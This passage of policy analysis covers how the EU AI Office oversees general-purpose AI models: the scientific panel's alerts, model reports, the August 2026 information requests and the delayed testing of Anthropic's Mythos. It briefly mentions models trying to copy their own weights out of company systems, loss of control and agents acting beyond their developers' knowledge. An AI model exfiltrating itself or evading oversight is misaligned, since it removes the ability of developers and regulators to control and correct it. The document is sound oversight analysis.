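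The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include testing models, offensive hacking, the security of model weights, the measurement of training compute, and "emergent" risks such as deception and loss of control.

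Each member state, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), should have between one and three nationals on the panel, if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. People from these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national governments had pressed the Commission for the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI. He wanted specialists instead, especially people who had tested models independently of the companies that built them.

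The quotas limited how many seats could go to the kind of expert Zenner had in mind, but the membership published by the European Commission shows that they did not exclude such people. The 60 members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research; Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, which also tests other developers' models; and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, as do Norway and Iceland, but Liechtenstein has none. Eleven members come from other countries, one fewer than the rules allow.

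Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society, is vice-chair. The panel recommends candidates for these posts from among its members, and the Commission makes the appointments.

Panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any jobs, consultancies, research funding and investments in the field, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The form covers jobs and funding in the previous five years, but past employment with a provider does not disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience is useful to a panel that has to judge what happens inside these companies,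 as long as the public knows about it.

The rules contain no comparable test for ties to the Commission. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, was still on the list of panel members when the Commission last updated it on 5 November. The Office and the Joint Research Centre also jointly run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. This makes confidential documents easier to handle, but it also means that a panel unhappy with the Office's inaction would have to work through the Office's own staff. Article 68 offers some protection because it forbids members to take instructions from anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

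### What the panel needs before it can send an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel may send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel is not required to send one. An alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

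"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, which suits a warning, because a warning loses its value if the experts have to wait for proof. But the risk must be concrete and come from a particular model. The panel could alert the Office to a model that helps novices make a pathogen. A general concern that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor would not clearly qualify, however serious the experts thought it.

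The European Commission also set different levels of support for the panel's actions. Three members are enough to ask for a public hearing with outside experts and companies, which the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise. A request for a provider's documents needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 people. A qualified alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 people, however many take part in the vote. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. If the panel can use that method for alerts, it will be much easier to collect 31 votes from members who mostly work at universities.

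Only the member leading a task, known as the rapporteur, can submit a request for documents. The request must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the documents and that it asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to assess the request and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the provider under Article 91. The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests and how it handled them.

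Even when a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in all, may see what the provider sends, and only for a limited time. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would therefore have to come from members who had not read the documents. Those members would have to rely on what their colleagues could tell them without breaching confidentiality.

If the Office takes its full two weeks over the documents and another two over the alert, the procedure takes four weeks, plus the time the provider needs to answer and the panel needs to vote. The panel can avoid most of this delay by sending an alert based on public evidence and leaving the Office to demand the documents. This is probably better when a release is close.

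Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. For an unrequested alert, they may recover only travel costs. It is also unclear whether members working on their own initiative can request documents, because that right belongs to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat.

### What the Office must do with an alert

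Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The wording of Recital 163, that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", sounds firmer, but recitals help to interpret the law and do not create duties.

Under the implementing regulation, the AI Office must evaluate every alert and, within two weeks of receiving a complete one, either close it or decide to request information, evaluate the model or call for corrective measures. This deadline does not apply to complaints from companies that build on a model or to notifications from providers.

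The Office has two weeks to decide whether to start an inquiry after the scientific panel issues an alert. It can extend this deadline by asking for more information, because the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may do this. If the panel suspects that a small model belongs in the systemic-risk category, the Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to designate it.

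When the Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and the secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closes an alert. This omission is strange because the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for help. Without reasons, the panel cannot easily tell whether the Office disagreed about the danger, lacked the legal power to act or was short of staff. It also cannot know whether better evidence would change the outcome.

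### The panel's first six months

The Commission originally planned to use the panel much earlier. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission believed the AI Office could act on alerts from August 2025 to assess systemic risks and capabilities, even with few formal tools. Bertuzzi described this interim arrangement as key to encouraging companies to sign the Code of Practice.

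But the panel did not exist when that year began. Experts could apply until 14 September 2025, six weeks after the providers' duties had started, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). There was therefore no panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months they were supposed to cover. The Commission's account of that year mentions no alerts.

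The delay removed a check while the Office depended largely on what the companies chose to tell it. Independent experts could have alerted it to public evidence a provider had played down or overlooked, and the Commission could have used that evidence to support a designation.

On 9 October 2026 the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel, which Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen opened. The members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Virkkunen's attendance suggests that the panel can get senior politicians' attention without a formal vote. The panel has since supplied some of the questions that the Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic.

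The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, in Brussels and online. The members met in person for the first time, nearly six months after their appointment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office told them about its first enforcement actions and asked them to suggest topics for future work. They also discussed the scope of the panel's "initial work" on evaluations, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel can already answer the Office's questions and supply its own, but its systematic work on these risks was still at the planning stage.

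No qualified alert is publicly known as of 25 November 2026, when the Commission published its account of that meeting. The panel may still have sent one, because the public has no reliable way of finding out about an alert that the Office has closed. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but the regulation does not mention alerts among the documents to publish. The Office has to inform the AI Board only if it is about to act on an alert, and panel members may not reveal confidential information that they learn through their work.

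## Model reports and the first formal requests for information, August 2026

Signatories of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter have promised to send the AI Office some of the evidence they hold about their models. The Office has to ask for everything else, and since August 2026 it has been able to do so by formal request.

### What signatories send unprompted

Signatories must give the Office two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company deals with systemic risk in general, and the Model Report describes how it has done so for a particular model.

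Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a Framework must outline the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It must also include:

- the points in a model's development, set for example by training compute, at which the company runs lighter extra tests
- the risk levels, or "tiers", by which the company decides whether a model is acceptable, and the safeguards that each tier calls for
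- an estimate of when the company expects to build a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far
- any process by which governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk

The estimate is the most useful item for early warning because it concerns models that do not exist yet. A company may give a range of dates or probabilities, but it has to explain its assumptions. If the company expects a model to reach its risk tier for help with biological weapons within a year, the Office has up to a year to find specialists.

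The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study, lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It identifies this allocation as the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarifying, and includes a checklist for companies.

A company must confirm its Framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. It must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate or its staff are not following it.

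The Model Report covers the model's design, abilities and expected uses, the results of risk assessments and tests, and the safeguards. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, or justify having used none. It must also tell the Office about anything about the model that changes systemic risk more broadly, such as a training technique that makes the same abilities much cheaper to develop.

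This report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for going ahead and the changes to the wider risk, but it can leave out the detailed test results.

Suppose a signatory releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027, and uses all the time the Code allows:

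| Document | Latest date for the Office to receive it |
|---|---|
| Framework | 22 February |
| Interim Model Report | 1 March |
| Full Model Report | 22 March |
| Six-monthly update of the Model Report | 1 September |

The Office would receive the general document a week before release and the detailed evidence three weeks after release. The Code does not give officials time to read a Model Report before the public can use the model, and a company does not need their approval to release the model. For an open-weight model, the Office would receive the full report after the weights were public.

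The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models, and a company can skip it if, for example, the model has not changed. A company must also revise the report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, perhaps because of a serious incident or because new tools have made the model more capable. If the company itself plans the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. This gives better protection than the rule for incidents, which allows the company a "reasonable" time to finish the update and five more business days to send it.

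### Providers that did not sign

Meta and other non-signatories have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as signatories, but the Code's delivery dates do not apply to them. The Office can request their technical documentation, which must include the training compute, evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, adversarial testing.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 expect a non-signatory with a systemic-risk model to report its measures to the Office, and suggest that it compare them with the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how the company works. The guidelines are not binding, so a non-signatory that has notified the Office of its model misses no legal deadline if it volunteers nothing at release. The Office would then learn what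 the company had tested only from its reply to a formal request.

### The technical compliance dialogues

The Act does not mention the technical compliance dialogues, which developed in the year before the Office's enforcement powers began. The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not carried out every commitment in that first year.

Providers seem to have been comfortable with supervision before August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of general-purpose AI providers, called it "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

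Informal conversations can warn the AI Office of problems while a model is still training, before any Model Report is due. An engineer may also mention a puzzling result that a lawyer would remove from a formal reply. But the company chooses what to disclose. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new hacking-oriented model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

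No minutes or summaries of the dialogues are publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office learned of any danger from them. The European Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogues are "not sufficient", and it first used those powers within about three weeks of getting them.

### How a formal request works

The power to demand documents and answers is in Article 91. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, which carries the amended text, sets out a short procedure:

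1. The AI Office may first invite the provider to a "structured dialogue". This step is optional.
2. The Commission sends a request. It must state the legal basis and the purpose, specify the information required, set a period for the reply and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. The provider, or its representative in the Union, "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for what it contains.

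Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This could include internal test results, emails about a security flaw or an outside evaluator's unpublished report. Apart from the scientific panel's requests, each question has to serve an assessment of compliance, so officials cannot ask simply to learn what the next models will be able to do. Article 91 applies only to providers, so it does not oblige a cloud company or an outside evaluator to answer.

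The Act sets no deadline for replies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission set one, but the Commission must weigh the provider's interests against the need for speed. It could therefore allow only a few days in an emergency. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline, giving reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

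The same regulation has a rule on "real or near real-time information" that a provider shares through an API, with the Commission setting the method and duration. The rule does not specify when a provider must agree to such a feed. Live figures on attempts to use a model for hacking, for example, could alert officials to a sudden rise long before they could draft a letter asking about it.

The fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as to failures to answer. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can impose the fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing.

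The fine is therefore a slow way to get an answer. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but only in a sentence on setting the amount. The paragraph that grants the power refers only to fines, so it is doubtful whether the Commission can charge a company for each day it fails to answer. The fine works mainly as a deterrent. The limitation period is five years, and each new request restarts it, up to a maximum of ten years.

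Providers probably have one defence against answering. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts that count against it, but may not make it admit to breaking the law. If the courts apply the same rule here, a provider would not have to concede that its risk assessment was inadequate, but it would have to hand over its test results, which matter more for warning of risks.

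### Did providers have to answer the August letters?

Mätzler reports that the first letters under this power were headed "Simple request for information". The heading suggests that replies were voluntary, because a company may decline to answer a "simple request" in EU competition law. However, a law-firm article on Mondaq describes the letters as formal and legally binding.

A model provider must answer a request for information sent under Article 91. The article has only one kind of request, which the provider "shall" answer, and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine. The procedural regulation of July 2026 does not add a voluntary kind.

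The voluntary version appears elsewhere in the Act, which probably explains the confusion. The AI Omnibus added Article 75a, which covers the Office's supervision of AI products built by the same company as their model, such as a chatbot. The Office may question the makers of these products "by simple request or by decision", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* page. The table compares the three instruments, and its amounts for products come from Mondaq.

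| | Request under Article 91 | Simple request under Article 75a | Decision under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | General-purpose AI models | AI products that the Office supervises | AI products that the Office supervises |
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

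A company could argue, with some basis, that the Commission cannot impose a legal obligation through an ordinary letter with a reassuring title. Under Article 75a, a binding demand must be a formal decision and mention the right to go to court. Article 91 requires neither, and the request need only indicate the fines for bad answers, not the fine for failing to answer. But the argument would have to overcome the words "shall supply", and it is more likely to help a company reduce a fine than to free it from the duty to answer.

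The Commission's choice of heading could still weaken its position. If a letter told a provider that it did not have to reply, the provider could hardly be negligent for staying silent. The text of the letters is not public, so this possibility remains. Answering any questions based on Article 75a instead of Article 91 would also have been voluntary, but the known questions concern providers' duties for their models.

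### The requests of August 2026

The Commission asked about two subjects. It put the first group of questions to developers of the most advanced models, about safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a summary by a compliance firm, the Commission wanted evidence on four points:

- how the company prevents people or other AI systems from stealing the model
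- what access it gives to external evaluators
- what it did about their safety recommendations
- how it monitors use of the model after release

The mention of theft by AI systems reflects a concern already in the Code. Signatories must protect their models against insider threats, which include a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

The second group of questions concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that these letters went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission asked them how they comply with EU copyright rules and told them to provide the summaries. The grace period for older models may justify some of the missing summaries.

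The accounts differ on how the two groups relate. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), a Commission spokesman told the news service MLex that "more than 30" companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests on the two subjects combined. Mätzler describes requests to model providers in general, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Neither account shows how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

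Sources also disagree about the date of the letters. Mätzler gives Monday 24 August, and Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. Borak's report appeared on 26 August, after letters had already gone out, so 29 August must be wrong for at least the first of them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the French version of its interview with Henna Virkkunen, says only that the Commission used its powers "this week". The best-supported date is 24 August, because Mätzler's firm represents companies that deal with the Office. The Commission may have sent some letters later that week, and 26 August is probably the day its spokesman spoke about them.

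The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen told European news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), a report by the German agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung, described the demands as binding. The Chinese companies are an important test because the Office has fewer informal ways to learn about them than about American signatories.

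On 9 November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied and that the Office was analysing the answers, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in the Lisbon newspaper *Diário de Notícias*. She was speaking about the safety questions to the main AI companies, so her remark may not cover every company that received a copyright letter. The Commission has not published the replies or any conclusions from them. By the time she spoke, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' attacks on other organisations. In early December, a spokesperson said that the Commission was still reviewing those two companies' replies, according to *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, a German summary of a Bloomberg story.

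### What the answers can reveal before harm occurs

The question about evaluators' recommendations is probably the most useful of the four on safety. An outside expert who has tested the model may already have found a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, so a recommendation that the company ignored gives the Office a specific problem to investigate. A signatory's Model Report should include any available evaluator's report, but it may not cover what the company did in response.

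How much outside evaluation the Office can demand depends on whether the company signed the Code. Virkkunen told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluations and adversarial testing but does not specify who must carry them out, and the Act's recitals mention independent testing as one option. The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless, for example, the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched and found nobody qualified. A signatory that admits it used none may have broken its commitments. Meta, which did not sign, could give the same answer and still comply with the Act if its own tests were good enough.

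The question about theft also covers precautions that a company takes in advance, such as access controls, security audits and plans for dealing with a dishonest employee, so officials can ask for improvements before anyone steals the model's weights. The answers are hard to check, because Article 91 does not let officials visit a data centre or question engineers. They see only the company's description of its defences, which will omit any serious gap the company has not noticed.

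By asking how a company monitors for misuse after a model's release, the Office can find out in advance whether the company would notice an attack. Any misuse the monitoring has caught has already happened, although it can warn of larger misuse to come.

The copyright letters offer little direct warning, but the replies could reveal that a developer should have notified the Commission and did not. Training a dense model with about 167 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP under the simple compute formula. If a company's reply shows that it used that much text, the Office can ask for the parameter count, which the company must keep in its technical documentation.

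In its follow-up questions, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, although it had also received reports from the companies. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A request for information cannot solve that problem, because a company can report only what it has discovered.

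The other constraint is time, because a newer model can easily replace the one a question is about before the answer arrives. DeepSeek took less than four weeks to go from V3 to its stronger successor R1. Virkkunen confirmed 11 weeks after the best-supported date of the letters that the replies had arrived, though some may have arrived much earlier. Officials were still reading them. Answers about security practice or the treatment of evaluators stay useful for longer, because those change more slowly.

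If a reply reveals an urgent danger, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The procedural regulation allows such measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, which it could base on a reply showing poor security or a missing risk assessment. A dangerous new ability would not be enough if the developer had followed every rule.

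## Testing models directly: the power to evaluate and the wait for Claude Mythos

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model directly instead of relying only on the provider's answers. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to do so without the provider's agreement.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the Office two grounds for evaluating a model:

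- It may assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient".
- It may investigate systemic risks at Union level, if the model is already in the systemic-risk category.

The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but it normally has to request information first and find the reply insufficient. The Act does not define "insufficient". A refusal or an evasive reply would qualify, but it is less clear whether a complete reply would qualify merely because the Office cannot check it.

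The risk ground is more useful for early warning. Officials may test a model because they are worried about what it can do, even if its provider has followed every rule, and they do not have to request information first. The Act mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a particular reason to evaluate a model, but the Office can act without one. The main restriction is that the model must already count as a systemic-risk model. If a model below the compute threshold appeared to have a dangerous ability, the Commission would have to designate it first, or the Office would have to rely on the compliance ground.

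On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent. The Act sets no time limit for the consultation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March. Article 92 does not require the consultation to happen at a meeting, so the Office could presumably write to the members in an emergency.

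The Office may also invite the provider to a structured dialogue about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access, as it may before requesting information. The evaluation itself is optional too, because the law provides only that the Office "may" conduct one.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 lists what this access can include. The table adds what each kind of access would let testers do.

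| Access | Use in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| An API | Put questions and tasks to the model, usually with the provider's filters in place |
| Source code | Examine the software that trains or runs the model |
| Model weights | Run a copy separately, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards come off |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Check how the provider runs and protects it |
| The system's state during an interaction | Look at what the system is processing, and change it to see how the behaviour changes |
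| Internal access, up to the level that employees have | Test versions that customers never see |

Testers who have only ordinary API access may learn little about how dangerous a model is. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they know that a safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do for someone who stole its weights and removed the safeguard. The regulation therefore requires providers to remove technical constraints that would "materially impede" the evaluation.

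The Commission must request access by formal decision, and the decision must set a deadline. There is no minimum period, so the Commission could demand access within days. The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model replies and how much text it can process. These matter because testers may need to run the same task hundreds of times, and a provider's usual limits on customers could stretch a week's work over months. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

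The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as this is necessary to protect them. Otherwise, the provider could read the questions and train the next version to pass the tests. However, switching off the logs could also hide misuse of the testers' accounts.

Providers may dispute how far these demands can go. The Act mentions source code, but only the Commission's regulation mentions weights and employee-level access. The Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably covers both. Access must still be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so a provider would have a strong argument against handing over its weights for a check on its copyright policy.

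### Who may carry out the tests

The Office can evaluate a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose experts through a public call, which may produce a standing list, or through ordinary public procurement. The quickest way is to appoint members of the scientific panel, which requires no selection procedure.

The Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources an expert shares with a provider when it judges the expert's independence. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission. Experts must have access to adequate security procedures and keep what they learn confidential. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

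These criteria are hard to reconcile with the need for experience. The people who have tested the most advanced models have usually done so under contract to the companies that built them, and the Code of Practice encourages such contracts. Under the regulation, the Commission must take the criteria into account but can still appoint an expert who has worked under such a contract.

The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. In early December, the Commission was still reviewing their replies. The Act does not require the Commission to announce evaluations, so one could already be under way. But in November an open letter from three policy organisations urged the Commission to go beyond its information requests and begin evaluations,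 which suggests that people who follow the Office closely did not know of any.

### Claude Mythos, April to September 2026

Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a version of its Claude model, in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the company claimed that Mythos outperformed most humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. Because this ability could help attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic did not release the model generally. It set up Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, which could use the model only for defence.

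Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Mythos by April. It cannot compel companies to cooperate, so it worked under a voluntary arrangement. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the other early users were mainly American, including government agencies and several banks.

The pressure on Anthropic grew in May. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, warning that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asking her to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. The following week, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model. IAPP reported that George Osborne,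 the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the talks, wrote to the Commission about helping to defend Europe's institutions and utilities.

Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and afterwards offered ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) broke the news on 1 June. ENISA could not use the model until the EU had set up a secure way to do so. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source close to the talks as saying that the priority was to agree terms and set up a framework for secure access on the European side.

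According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the United States government then issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, by then the current version, or Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide, and its own employees outside the United States lost access. After the government lifted the ban on 30 June, Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations.

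On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier credited "our constructive collaboration with Anthropic". Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted the delay from the offer, but access came about five months after Anthropic's announcement in April.

The version of Mythos that ENISA received was not 5.1, the latest, according to the Commission. An insider told Techzine that the British institute had not received 5.1 either. The Next Web reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has explained exactly which configuration ENISA is testing, and a version with its safeguards active can produce very different results from one without them.

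ENISA's role also limits how useful its tests are to the AI Office. ENISA helps European organisations defend their systems and cannot enforce the AI Act, and its access to Mythos is explicitly for defensive use. Its experts can use the model to look for holes in European software before attackers find them. This is valuable, but it is different from assessing how much Mythos would help an attacker, or whether Anthropic has reduced that risk as the Act requires. The press reports name ENISA as the tester, not the AI Office. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the Office, so its findings may reach the Office, but neither body has published any.

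Everything known about the testing arrangement, from the offer in May to Regnier's thanks in September, suggests that it is voluntary. The Commission has not indicated that it used its power to test models under Article 92. The Next Web presents the tests as an early example of the AI Act at work and cites Article 55 as the source of the power, but that article sets out providers' duties.

### Whether Article 92 would have brought access sooner

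ENISA's tests became public 104 days after the San Francisco meeting. For the first 65 days, the Commission had no power to demand access. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August "where necessary". For the last 39 days, the Commission could have ordered Anthropic to provide access by a fixed date, if Mythos fell within the Act.

If Article 92 had applied in April, it would have been most useful in the first weeks. The Commission met with Anthropic four or five times that spring without getting access, and a deadline backed by a fine would have changed those conversations. Anthropic might still have argued that a model it had given to a small, mostly American group was not yet on the EU market. The Commission would have had to settle that point before enforcing anything.

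The power to evaluate models would have been much less useful in June. A Commission decision cannot override an American directive, so Anthropic would have had to break either EU or American law. European officials could not have avoided the restriction by travelling to California, because it depended on nationality. The Commission could perhaps have appointed an American expert, but that expert might have been unable to describe the results to European colleagues.

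Article 92 also would not have created a secure place to test the model, and a company worried about theft of its most dangerous model could reasonably ask where officials planned to run it. The June talks were partly about safeguards on the European side, and the Commission and ENISA are still working on a blueprint for access to advanced models. The blueprint includes a secure testing platform, built with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Techzine reports that the platform is due by the end of 2026.

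OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. The new powers may not be the reason, since OpenAI had been willing to share a model in May, before the Commission could compel anyone. The institute in London had no legal powers and still tested Mythos months before any EU body, probably because it already had skilled testers, secure arrangements and a working relationship with Mythos's developer. But a voluntary arrangement lasts only while the company wants it to, and the institute reportedly failed to get Mythos 5.1.

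Article 92 is therefore most likely to matter when a provider is reluctant and no foreign government stands in the way. But an EU official conceded to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The official also said that a delay like the one over Mythos could happen again.

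Whether testing comes before or after release matters as much as the delay. ENISA began testing Astra after its release, when customers were already starting to use it. Late testing was less of a problem with Mythos, because Anthropic had kept the model from the public and defenders could still fix vulnerabilities. That protection depended on Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because Article 92 does not oblige a provider to wait for the Office's results before release.

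Testers need nobody's permission to download an open-weight model, so Article 92 would help them only before the developer published the weights. In October, ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, confirmed that the agency was testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure systems, according to Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*. ENISA has not disclosed which models or methods it uses.

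### The people available to test models

The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and administrative assistants, and AFP reported around 125 in October 2026. Only some of them work on general-purpose models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen gave higher figures in June, in a reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. She counted more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

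More staff were due to arrive when enforcement began. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* described about 40 new contract posts in two units, and The Next Web wrote that the Office began enforcement with a team of 36.

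These figures conflict, because with the 38 recruits added to June's 140 staff, the Office would have had nearly 180 people by the autumn, far more than the 125 reported in October. The published total may be out of date or exclude some contract staff. A fair guess is that 40 to 80 people work on the safety of advanced models. The higher figure is correct only if all the recruits joined the safety unit, and some probably did not, because the Office also supervises products. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported an earlier plan to hire 53 people, partly for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI products under official supervision.

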